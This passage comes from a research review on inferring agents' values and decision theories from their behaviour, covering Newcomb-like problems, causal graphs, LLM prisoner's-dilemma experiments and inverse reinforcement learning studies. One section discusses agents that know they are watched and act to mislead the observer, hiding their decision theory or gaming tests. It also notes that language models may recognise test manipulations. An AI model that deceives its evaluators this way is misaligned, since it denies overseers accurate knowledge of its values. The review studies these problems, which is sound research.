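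An observer can also offer to sell the agent something. Suppose that before the forecast in the original problem, the agent can pay to be irrevocably bound to take one box. A CDT agent that can predict its own choice expects 11,000 dollars if it remains free and 990,000 if it is bound, so it will pay up to 979,000. EDT and FDT agents would take one box anyway, so they have no reason to pay. If the boxes are transparent, the observer could sell blindfolds. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay not to see whether the box is full. A CDT agent has no use for a blindfold once the forecast is made, since it takes both boxes either way. An FDT agent has no use for one either, since it never expects information to harm it.

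### What causal graphs add to the list

A learner that considers only three theories may be considering too few. MacDermott and colleagues use "mechanised causal graphs" to show how the theories are related and which alternatives those three leave out. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has one node each for the agent's decision, the forecast and the payoff. A mechanised graph pairs each of these with a second node that determines how the first responds to its causes. The decision's second node is the agent's decision rule. An arrow runs from the decision rule to the forecast's second node, but none runs from the decision to the forecast.

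In this graph, an EDT agent infers its rule from its decision, and the forecast from its rule. A CDT agent intervenes on its decision, which cuts the link from the rule to the decision and leaves the forecast unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which determines both the decision and the forecast. If the boxes are transparent, the EDT agent can already see what the predictor did, so its decision gives it no further evidence about the forecast.

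Drawn this way, the theories differ in two respects that the three-way comparison does not separate. One is whether the agent treats its choice as evidence, as a physical cause, or as the output of a computation that may happen in several places. The other is whether it updates on what it has observed. An "updateless" agent ranks rules that specify an act for each possible observation, and follows the best rule even when its observations make another act look better. Combining the two gives six theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare them on both versions of Newcomb's problem and on a prisoner's dilemma played against an agent with identical source code.

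| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

A learner can mispredict an agent whose decision theory is missing from its list, such as updateless CDT. An agent that follows updateless CDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because its rule physically causes the predictor's forecast. A learner that considered only the original three theories would conclude that the agent follows FDT and expect it to cooperate with its twin. The agent would instead defect, because its rule does not physically cause its twin's rule.

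The six theories produce only four different patterns in these three problems. EDT and updateful FDT choose differently in another puzzle, XOR Blackmail, where a letter demanding money arrives only if either the reader's house has termites or she will pay, but not both. Updateless EDT and FDT seem to differ only in cases like the smoking lesion. MacDermott and colleagues say some philosophers question whether such cases are well-defined, and they themselves think updateless EDT is probably good enough to stand in for FDT.

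### Beliefs as a third unknown

So far the observer has assumed that the agent understands the game. But someone who takes one box may be a causal decision theorist who believes that her choice can affect the past. Let c be the probability she gives to the hypothesis that her choice brings about the forecast, which then matches it with probability q. Under CDT, taking one box is better for her by

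c × (2q − 1) × 1,000,000 − s

With 1,000 dollars in the transparent box and q at 0.99, this is positive if c is above about 0.1 per cent, so she can be 99.8 per cent sure that her choice has no effect on the forecast and still take one box.

Changing the stakes doesn't solve this problem. If c is 0.5 and the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, she switches to taking both boxes when the sure sum reaches 490,000. At an accuracy of 0.75, she switches at 250,000. Her switching point rises with the predictor's accuracy, as an EDT agent's does, and if c is 1, the two switching points are identical. By changing the stakes, the observer can rule out a fixed liking for one box, but not a mistaken belief about causes.

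A further experiment might help, in which a coin tossed after the forecast decides whether the agent gets one box or both, and the observer asks which result the agent would pay for. An agent that thinks taking one box causes the million to be there will pay for the one-box result. An EDT agent that accepts that nobody could have foreseen the coin toss will pay for the two-box result. But an EDT agent that suspects the predictor can foresee coin tosses too will also pay for the one-box result, so the observer would also have to find out what the agent believes about the predictor.

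Not knowing an agent's beliefs is a problem even when the observer knows everything else. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an observer can predict how an AI system will behave in a new environment. They assume that the system evaluates its actions causally, choosing whatever it thinks will cause the best results, and that the observer knows its values, because the observer can see how well each outcome scores. They also assume that the system is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it.

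Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can see, and two of the types have blood pressure in a state that can be called "raised". (Bellot and colleagues just give it the value 1.) The first treatment works for two types and the second for three, so the system prefers the second. Now suppose it has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure in the raised state. Two models of the world fit all the earlier observations equally well:

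| Share of patients for whom the treatment works | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drug, in either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, if the first model is right | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, if the second model is right | 80% | 40% |

The models differ only about how patients whose blood pressure isn't naturally raised would respond if the drug raised it. Nobody has seen this happen. The system might believe either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

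The system's past behaviour narrows the possibilities a little. Without any data, the system could believe that the second treatment's advantage is anywhere between −100 and +100 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues show that, with the data, the advantage it believes in must lie between −40 and +80. In other examples the range might exclude zero, which would settle the prediction. This is more likely if the conditions in the new environment were already common in the old one.

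Even when Bellot and colleagues fix the agent's decision theory and values, uncertainty about its beliefs is enough to leave its next choice open. A learner that also has to infer the decision theory has a harder problem, because a surprising choice in a new environment could mean that the agent follows an unexpected theory or that it has an unexpected model of the world.

Varying the situations helps here too. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which one player commits to a strategy and another responds, such as rangers choosing a patrol and poachers choosing where to hunt. Suppose the rangers are at a site half the time. One poacher values hunting there at 4 when the rangers are away and 0 when they are present, while another values it at 2 in either case. Both expect 2, so they behave identically under this patrol, but only the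 first will leave if the rangers stay permanently. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, even unlimited observation of the responses to a single strategy isn't enough to choose a good strategy.

They therefore have the rangers choose patrols partly for what the poachers' responses will reveal. The loss from an imperfect estimate then falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of interactions, so the rangers need about four times as many interactions to halve it. Like Bellot and colleagues, they assume a known model of choice, in which each poacher follows the softmax and has correct beliefs about the patrol. The result supports the idea of designing choices to be informative, but it doesn't show that a designer could identify the poachers' decision theory.

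### Altruism or evidential reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma

It is hard to tell which decision theory people use from their choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Many cooperate with a stranger they will never meet again, although defecting would earn them more. They may care about the stranger's payoff, or they may think that the stranger probably reasons as they do and treat their own cooperation as evidence that the stranger will cooperate too.

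Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, propose a model of the second kind. A player assigns probability α to the other player making the same choice as her, and probability 1 − α to the other player choosing independently. She acts as if her choice influenced the other player's, which Daley and Sadowski treat as a mistake. But they note that an evidential decision theorist would behave the same way in these games, for a slightly different reason.

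Scale the payoffs so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Let x be the extra amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and y the amount she saves by defecting against a defector. If P is the chance that an independent opponent defects, the player cooperates when

α > (1 − α) × (P × y + (1 − P) × x)

This inequality has two unknowns, α and the player's belief P. But if an experimenter sets x equal to y, the bracket equals x and P drops out. The player then cooperates as long as x is below α / (1 − α). Someone who stops cooperating at x = 0.25, for example, has an α of 0.2. The experimenter can therefore measure α without knowing what the player expects of independent opponents, although α may still reflect either a belief about causes or a decision theory.

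An altruist behaves differently from a player who cooperates because of α. Daley and Sadowski's *Supplement to “Magical Thinking”* (2016) considers an altruist who adds a fraction a of the other player's payoff to his own. If he expects an independent opponent to defect for certain, he cooperates when a × (1 + x) is greater than y. For example, if a is 0.4 and y is 0.6, he defects when x is 0.25, because 0.4 × 1.25 is 0.5, but cooperates when x is 1, because 0.4 × 2 is 0.8. A larger x makes him more willing to cooperate, since the defector receives more. It makes no difference to the player who cooperates because of α, since his condition for cooperating doesn't contain x when P is 1. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by varying x, at least if each has only one motive.

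Daley and Sadowski also review experiments that suggest altruism doesn't fully explain cooperation. People "defect" more when they alone decide what both players receive, although an altruist should be equally generous in that case. In Shafir and Tversky's experiments, 37 per cent cooperated when both players moved at once, but only about 15 per cent did so after learning that the other player had cooperated. People who wanted to return a kindness should have cooperated more. However, another experiment found the opposite pattern when people played the sequential game many times without interruption, so the result may depend on the procedure.

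Morris and colleagues found that people cooperated more when they moved first than when they moved second, even though the second player didn't know what the first had done. This also counts against evidential reasoning, because an evidential reasoner has no reason to care about the order when the other player is just as similar either way. But someone who believes that her choice influences the other player's might well think it can affect only a choice still to be made. Similarly, Ellen Langer found that people bet more on a coin about to be tossed than on one already tossed whose result they hadn't seen. At least some human cooperation may therefore come from a mistaken belief about causes, and an observer who attributed it to EDT would be wrong.

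Language models offer a cleaner test in one respect, because an experimenter can tell them what to value. In Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues' *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), nine models played the game and were told to maximise their own points. Before choosing, each model was told how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator got 0. In Daley and Sadowski's terms, x and y are equal in this game, so beliefs about an independent opponent shouldn't matter.

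With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of them always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. This is close to what evidential reasoning predicts. If a model treats the score as the chance that the other player's choice will match its own, and otherwise expects the other player to defect, it should cooperate above 50 per cent. If it expects the opposite of its own choice whenever the two don't match, it should cooperate above 75 per cent. Because the scores rose in steps of ten, the switch should come at 60 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second.

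Of the remaining models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, as a CDT agent would, and GPT-4o chose largely at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent (70 per cent of the time) but never at 100 per cent. No theory considered here explains this pattern.

Kundu and colleagues also changed the payoffs. Multiplying them all by 3 or 10 made no real difference. When cooperating gave the other player a larger benefit at the same cost, three models began cooperating almost always at scores between 10 and 30 per cent. EDT predicts both results, because under EDT the choice depends only on the ratio of what a player gains from mutual cooperation to what she gains by defecting. An automated review of the models' written reasoning found that they often appealed to their own payoff and seldom to the total, which also makes altruism a less likely explanation.

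But some models cooperated when no decision theory gave them a reason to. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when these came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls, which give no evidence about how another agent plays a game. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored those scores, but cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the scores reached 100 per cent. Three models also cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. These models may have treated the word "similar" as a cue to cooperate. If so, we can infer less about how they weigh evidence from a choice that fits EDT at a high score than it first appears. The experimenters took ten samples of each decision, so small differences between models mean little, but differences as large as these are unlikely to be due to chance.

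### When the agent knows it is being watched

An agent that knows a learner is watching may choose its actions partly to influence what the learner concludes. As agilecaveman pointed out, it might take both boxes in Newcomb's problem to prove that it likes money. Such choices also make tests of its decision theory less reliable, even when the learner understands perfectly how the boxes work.

Suppose an observer tries to get more reliable evidence by having a CDT agent play Newcomb's game ten times, against a predictor that studies the agent's record. Repetition changes the game, because taking one box today can cause the predictor to fill the box tomorrow. Taking one box costs the agent 1,000 dollars, but this is worth it if it raises the chance of getting the million dollars tomorrow by more than 0.1 percentage points. The agent may therefore take one box in the first nine games and both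 boxes only in the last. After nine games, an observer who ignored the agent's concern for its record would be confident that it follows EDT.

An agent may also want to hide its decision theory, perhaps because others will treat it better if they think it follows another. With the usual sums, a CDT agent can pass for an EDT agent by taking only one box, which costs it 1,000 dollars a game. An EDT agent can pass for a CDT agent only by taking both boxes, which it expects to cost it 979,000 dollars. If the agent might be pretending, one-boxing is therefore weaker evidence of EDT than two-boxing is of CDT. The observer can remove this difference by raising the sure sum to 490,000 dollars, which makes either pretence cost the agent 490,000 dollars.

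Even choices on which the decision theories usually agree can become Newcomb-like if a learner has already forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast. Taking cash from a table usually involves no predictor, but someone may have put the cash there only because the learner expected the agent to leave it. A CDT agent will ignore that forecast and an FDT agent won't, so the observer can no longer assume that the theories agree. The learner's conclusions after the choice are easier to handle, because the observer only has to include their effects in the payoffs and know what the agent thinks the learner will do.

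Hiding the observer would avoid these problems only if the agent also believed that nobody was watching. The rangers' method in Bergerault and colleagues' paper relies on poachers responding to each patrol as well as they can and never trying to mislead anyone about what they want. A poacher who understood the method could hunt for a week in a place he cared less about to send the next patrol there. Even an unannounced test may not stay secret from a language model. Kundu and colleagues disclosed that some of their similarity scores were meaningless, and they warn that later tests may be less valid once models are familiar with such manipulations.

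## Experiments in learning how the observed agent decides

A learner can choose among CDT, EDT and FDT only because philosophers have written those theories down. People also decide in ways that no theory recommends, for example by giving in to temptation or misjudging a risk. Some researchers have added such habits to the learner's model of the agent as adjustable parameters. Others have tried to learn the whole decision procedure from data.

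### Temptation as an adjustable parameter

The restaurant study that Armstrong and Mindermann discussed, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), used adjustable parameters. Its learner inferred both what an agent likes and how it discounts the future. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away might be worth 1 / (1 + d) of what it would be worth today. Such an agent prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, because half of 110 is only 55. It also prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, because 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31, but on the thirtieth day it switches to preferring the 100 dollars.

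The agent may or may not foresee this. Suppose it values a donut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 10. The donut shop is six steps away, and the cafe is two steps past it. At the start, the cafe is worth 10/9, or 1.11, and the donut 6/7, or 0.86, so the agent sets out for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the cafe 3.3. A "naive" agent, which expected to stick to its plan, eats the donut. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a nine-step route that avoids the donut shop, because the cafe is still worth 1 by that route, more than the donut's 0.86.

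Evans and colleagues' learner used Bayes' rule to infer five things at once: the agent's tastes, its beliefs about which restaurants were open, its type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting), how steeply it discounted, and how noisy its choices were. In one example, the agent ate at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once, after a detour. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and had to explain the cafe visit as noise. The full learner put the probability that the agent preferred the cafe at 0.59. That probability rose when the learner started with a lower probability that the agent's choices were very noisy.

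Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them also inferred that the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is compatible with an even split. There was also no real diner whose tastes could be used to check the inference, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. The people and the learner may have agreed because they shared normative assumptions, for instance that a detour around a donut shop shows self-control.

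Even a single bias can correspond to several decision procedures. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads an agent to reverse its preferences over time. With any other kind, a modeller also has to decide how the agent handles its own future preference changes.

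In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) explains temptation differently. In his model, an impulsive "system 1" values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while a deliberate "system 2" values them at −1 and 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overruling system 1 takes effort, at a rate ψ. The smoothie is therefore worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the agent drinks the smoothie if ψ is below 2.

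If the snack is for tomorrow, both systems discount it, system 1 more steeply. With Peysakhovich's discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the person chooses the smoothie if ψ is below 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will eat a donut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich simulated such agents in a small grid with both snacks. Many of them walked around the donut to reach the smoothie, but those that started close to the donut ate it. A learner that assumed a single rational planner therefore inferred that the agents liked donuts, even though it knew the true discount rates and had 50 walks from every starting square. An assistant that relied on this inference would bring donuts to people on a diet. A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

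Having two systems in the model wasn't always enough to infer the agent's preferences correctly. Peysakhovich simulated one kind of system 1 that anticipates being overruled later and another that doesn't. A learner that wrongly assumed system 1 did not anticipate this got the preferences wrong, but one that made the opposite mistake ranked the snacks correctly.

The two-system model also needs somebody to decide which system's values count. Peysakhovich says the model can show whether an intervention helps a person, provided system 2's values are the person's true values. No record of what people eat could support that assumption. Someone who thought the diet was a response to social pressure might take system 1's values to be the true ones.

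### Fixing the values and learning the rest

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, make this kind of choice explicit by dividing everything that produces an agent's behaviour into a "normative" part, which the investigator fixes in advance, and a "descriptive" part, which the learner infers. Ordinary IRL infers the reward function and fixes everything else. In their experiments, they instead fixed the reward function and inferred three parameters of the decision procedure: how consistently the agent picks the better action, how optimistic it is, and how readily it changes its beliefs.

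One experiment simulated doctors who could keep testing a patient or stop and give a diagnosis. They lost 1 point for each test, gained 10 for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for a wrong one. One biased doctor treated each test result as stronger evidence than it was, while another interpreted the results correctly but was willing to stop on less evidence. Both tended to diagnose the disease after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would have waited for a third.

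Ordinary IRL could explain the doctors' haste only by inferring that they cared less about mistakes. It estimated that the first doctor weighed a wrong diagnosis 2.70 times as heavily as a correct one, and the second 2.60 times. The true ratio was 3.6. With margins of error of about 0.3, both estimates were too low, and they were too close together to distinguish the doctors. The learner that was given the reward function did distinguish the two biases.

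Jarrett and colleagues also applied their method to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which doctors decided whether to order a brain scan. They found that doctors seemed less optimistic about patients who were female, over 75, or carriers of a gene that raises the risk. But they had set the value of a scan themselves, and made it the same for every patient. If doctors thought a scan was more useful for a patient over 75, that difference would appear in the results as pessimism. Jarrett and colleagues call their results an "as-if" interpretation, not an account of how doctors actually think.

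More recent work lets the person's decision procedure vary between occasions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from an initial set of demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to features of the task that those demonstrations left unclear and collects a second set. It assumes that the person's values stay the same, but gives each set its own parameters for how reliably the person took each feature into account. If the person neglected a feature in the first set, the robot can therefore attribute this to inattention rather than infer that the feature doesn't matter to them.

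### Learning the whole procedure

All of these models require a researcher to think of the bias in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this requirement by having their learner represent the planner with a neural network.

The network was a "value iteration network". Value iteration is a standard way to compute the best policy. It starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly updates each value using the rewards and the values of neighbouring states. The value iteration network in this study performs ten rounds of a similar process, but learns from data how to update the values. It is also differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in any input or weight would alter the policy. A learner can therefore fit the observed behaviour by adjusting the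 planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

The twelve demonstrators were simulated agents in random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven of the squares. Six always took the action that seemed best to them: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that saw only nearby rewards, an overconfident agent that underestimated its risk of slipping sideways, and an underconfident agent that overestimated it. The other six were the same except that they chose by the softmax rule, which Shah and colleagues call "Boltzmann" choice. The learner saw each demonstrator's policy for 8,000 different grids.

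The learner needed assumptions, as the impossibility theorem implies. Shah and colleagues always assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, so one planner has to explain all 8,000 policies. This assumption rules out a planner that follows a different arbitrary rule in every grid, but not an agent that always minimises its reward, so each of their two algorithms adds another assumption.

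Algorithm 1 assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It trained the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind the remaining 1,000.

Algorithm 2 was given none of the demonstrator's rewards and assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent. It used the resulting planner to make an initial estimate of the demonstrator's rewards, then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

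For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent and then kept it fixed, as in ordinary IRL. They also ran the joint training without the near-optimal start. They scored each inferred reward function by computing the best policy for it and measuring how much of the attainable true reward that policy obtained. The table shows their overall averages, along with separate averages calculated from their figures for demonstrators with and without Boltzmann noise.

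| How the learner models the demonstrator | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimality | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Learns both together from a near-optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Learns both together without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

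Both algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption, but much of the advantage came from handling noisy demonstrators. With noise-free demonstrators, learning the planner was no better than assuming optimality. A learner that knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and used this to choose the better fixed assumption, would have averaged 85.7 per cent of the attainable reward, almost as much as Algorithm 2. The benefit was clearest with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where Algorithm 1 obtained about 99 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption.

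Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality did so well because a demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, even if it takes a strange route. An agent that knows the best square can go there and stay, so their score depends little on whether the learner got the smaller rewards right.

### A good predictor with useless rewards

Joint training without the near-optimal start almost completely failed to infer rewards, but it predicted behaviour best. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in each grid, kept the rewards in place, and tested how often each learned planner, combined with its inferred rewards, predicted the demonstrator's next move. For the optimal demonstrator, joint training without the near-optimal start was right 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 59.8 to 63.6 per cent for the other versions of the network. It also led by roughly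 seven to nine points for each of the five biased demonstrators without noise.

The inferred rewards must have contained some information about a demonstrator's goals, because the walls alone wouldn't show where it was heading. Presumably only the network trained alongside the rewards could use that information. An ordinary planner that optimised the same rewards directly didn't reach anywhere useful. The network and the rewards together described the agent well, but the division between them was arbitrary, much as the same behaviour can be described as maximising R or minimising −R.

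Steinhardt and Evans had warned that a learner can predict well and still infer the wrong values. This case is more troubling than one where the learner passes a test on data from the same game, because the walls in this test were new. A researcher choosing among these networks by predictive accuracy would have picked the one whose rewards were nearly worthless. The near-optimal start made the difference, and that assumption did not come from the demonstrations.

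### The price of a flexible planner

The network was also an imprecise planner. To find out how much this cost, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an almost exact version of value iteration that assumed an optimal demonstrator. When the demonstrator really was optimal, the inferred rewards earned 98.1 per cent of what was attainable, compared with 86.9 per cent under Algorithm 1. (For Algorithm 2 their text gives 86.2 per cent, but their full results attach that figure to a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn, and give 88.5 for the version in the table.)

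The exact planner also beat Algorithm 1 by between 5 and 15 points on all five biased demonstrators without noise. It assumed the wrong decision procedure for these agents, but modelling that procedure precisely worked better than Algorithm 1's rough model of the right one. However, the exact planner earned less than 10 per cent with two of the noisy demonstrators and averaged only 71.9 overall. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on biases researchers already know about, at least until differentiable planners improve.

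None of the twelve demonstrators differed in decision theory. The overconfident and underconfident agents come closest to doing so, because they plan with the wrong transition probabilities, and CDT and EDT also differ only in the probabilities they use in a one-shot Newcomb problem. Learning the planner helped little with these agents. For all four of them, including the noisy versions, Algorithm 1 did slightly worse than the better fixed assumption, and Algorithm 2 came within about two points of it. But misjudging the risk of slipping in these grids mostly changes an agent's route, whereas assuming the wrong probabilities in Newcomb's problem reverses the inferred values, so learning the right ones would help much more there.

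### Doing without a planner

Those experiments date from 2019. In 2025, *Supervised Reward Inference* tested its direct mapping from behaviour to rewards on the same grids. With every kind of demonstrator, the mapping came close to the maximum score and matched or beat Algorithm 1. The paper conjectures that the mapping did better because it doesn't require learning a planner and then working backwards through it.

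The method also coped with very strange demonstrators. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. The method also did well when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the learner could work out the right place from the wrong one. This is possible because the learner can use known rewards to detect that an agent habitually goes the opposite way from what it wants.

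The paper proves that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the inferred rewards approach the average of what a perfect Bayesian would believe. Whether that average is informative depends on the behaviour the learner observes. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of CDT and EDT agents, half of each kind like money and half dislike it, and the learner sees each agent play only Newcomb's game. About half of the one-boxers then like money and half dislike it, so the learner's best estimate is that a one-boxer doesn't care about money. If the learner also saw whether each agent took cash from a table, it could learn to infer their values correctly without identifying anyone's decision theory.

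This would get around the problem for anyone who wants to know only the values. But the agents in the training data must behave like the agents the learner is later used on, and somebody must already know what the training agents value. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the rewards. With human participants, the experimenter can offer money or points but has to assume that the participants care about these rewards.

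Another recent proposal, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), doesn't require known rewards. It looks for reward functions that could explain several imperfect demonstrators at once, instead of fitting a model of how likely each action is. The imperfections it covers are limited skill, limited resources and corrupted data. A one-boxer and a two-boxer who both like money may be equally skilled and equally well informed, so it isn't clear that a method for combining imperfect experts would help reconcile their choices.

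### Models trained to predict human choices

Another line of research starts from very large records of human choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text. The data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Training scored only the model's predictions of what participants did and ignored its predictions of the rest of the text.

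The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the responses of people who weren't in the training data better than the psychologists' specialised models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to a typical probability of about 64 per cent for the responses people actually gave, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. It also predicted choices in experiments that weren't in its training data, including a familiar game with a new story and a study of logical reasoning.

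Centaur takes a description of a situation and returns the probability of each response, so it approximates the policy π in Armstrong and Mindermann's notation. More data would improve the approximation but wouldn't separate values from procedure, because different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same π.

Binz and colleagues show that Centaur reproduces a variety of decision procedures. In the two-step task, psychologists distinguish people who plan using a model of how the game works from people who repeat choices that were rewarded. When Centaur played the game by itself, it produced both styles and mixtures of them, much as a human population does. But the researchers themselves told these styles apart, using a measure that psychologists had designed for this one task. Centaur has no separate part that a learner could read as the player's way of deciding.

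*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) examines what affects such models' predictions. It finds that larger models do better on new experiments, but that size isn't what improves predictions within the original collection. It also removes the instructions, stimuli, feedback and the person's earlier choices from the model's input in turn, to see how the predictions depend on each. This could show whether a prediction relies on the instructions, for example, but it doesn't separate what people want from how they pursue it.

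Such models might still help someone who supplies the division between values and decision procedure. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes later work in which researchers kept revising a simple, readable model of a single task until it predicted people nearly as well as Centaur did. A readable model can have one part for values and another for procedure, but its author has to decide what each part represents. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur as a candidate unified theory of the mind, despite the model's impressive predictions.

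Centaur's training data might be more useful than the model itself. In many of the experiments, people choose between options that pay out different amounts. A researcher who assumes that they want to earn as much as they can therefore has the known rewards that Algorithm 1 requires. In principle, the researcher could learn a planner from these choices and use it to infer values in other settings. But that planner would describe people and might not apply to other agents. In a study of simple economic games, Centaur correctly predicted human responses 64 per cent of the time, but those of an artificial agent with similar overall statistics only 35 per cent of the time.

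### Agents that follow none of the theories

An artificial agent may not have a decision theory at all. Bell and colleagues' ratifiability result implies that, in their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns the value of each action and never entirely stops exploring can settle only on taking both boxes. If it stops exploring, it can also settle on taking one box, because it no longer tries taking both and so never finds out that doing so would pay more.

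In their version of the game, the opaque box holds 10 if it is full, and the other box always holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability of each choice. Suppose an agent tries each option once, while it is still choosing at random and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and then always takes the option with the higher average payoff so far. If the opaque box was empty when the agent tried taking only that box, that option averages 0, and the agent takes both boxes forever for 5 a game. If it was full, that option averages 10. Taking both boxes may have paid 15 on the first try, in which case the agent chooses it again, but the predictor now expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the average soon drops below 10. Either way, the agent ends up taking one box forever.

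Two copies of the same program can therefore end up behaving differently, one as EDT recommends and the other as CDT does, depending on what was in the box the first time. Both repeat whichever choice has brought the highest reward, and neither would necessarily choose as those theories recommend in a new problem. An observer who sees only their settled behaviour might wrongly conclude that one follows EDT and the other CDT.

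Other agents never settle on a policy. In the problem "Death in Damascus", Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits for it there, so the best policy is to pick a city at random with equal probability. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't do this. It keeps going to one city until its estimate for that city falls below its estimate for the other, and then it switches. An agent that understood the problem and followed CDT, EDT or FDT wouldn't keep going to the city where it knew Death was expecting it. The learning agent could be described as a causal decision theorist with outdated beliefs, but then the observer has to infer those beliefs as well.

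Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's own probabilities, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. The agents cycled through the three moves, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that this pattern continues forever, but if it does, even the long-run share of each move never becomes stable. IRL usually assumes that the observed agent has a fixed policy, which an agent like this doesn't have.

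The way an agent learns affects which decision theory it resembles. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. These agents usually end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility. An observer who knows how an agent was trained may therefore be able to infer something about its decision theory, but only if the observer also knows details such as what the agent assigned values to and when it stopped exploring.

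None of the IRL experiments described here had a learner infer an agent's values in a Newcomb-like environment. Bell and colleagues built such environments, but used them to study how agents learn from rewards. An obvious experiment would be to put CDT, EDT and FDT agents with known rewards into games with a predictor, and test whether either of Shah and colleagues' algorithms could recover the rewards.

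Their network might not be able to represent all of these agents. Value iteration relies on the Bellman equation, under which the best policy always takes the action with the highest value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Bell and colleagues point out that this fails when the predictor responds to the policy itself. For an agent that always takes one box, taking one is worth 10 and taking both would be worth 15, but an agent that always takes both earns only 5. The problem disappears if the predictor forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy, because an ordinary Markov decision process can describe that game. An experimenter who chose that version for convenience would leave out the agents that are hardest for this kind of planner to represent.

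## Evidence other than choices

The circularity argument assumes that the learner's only evidence is behaviour. But a learner might also examine the agent's internal workings, ask people what they want and why, or see how an overseer scores an action. Any of these could avoid the circularity if the learner can interpret the evidence without already knowing the agent's decision theory.

### Values of outcomes and values of actions

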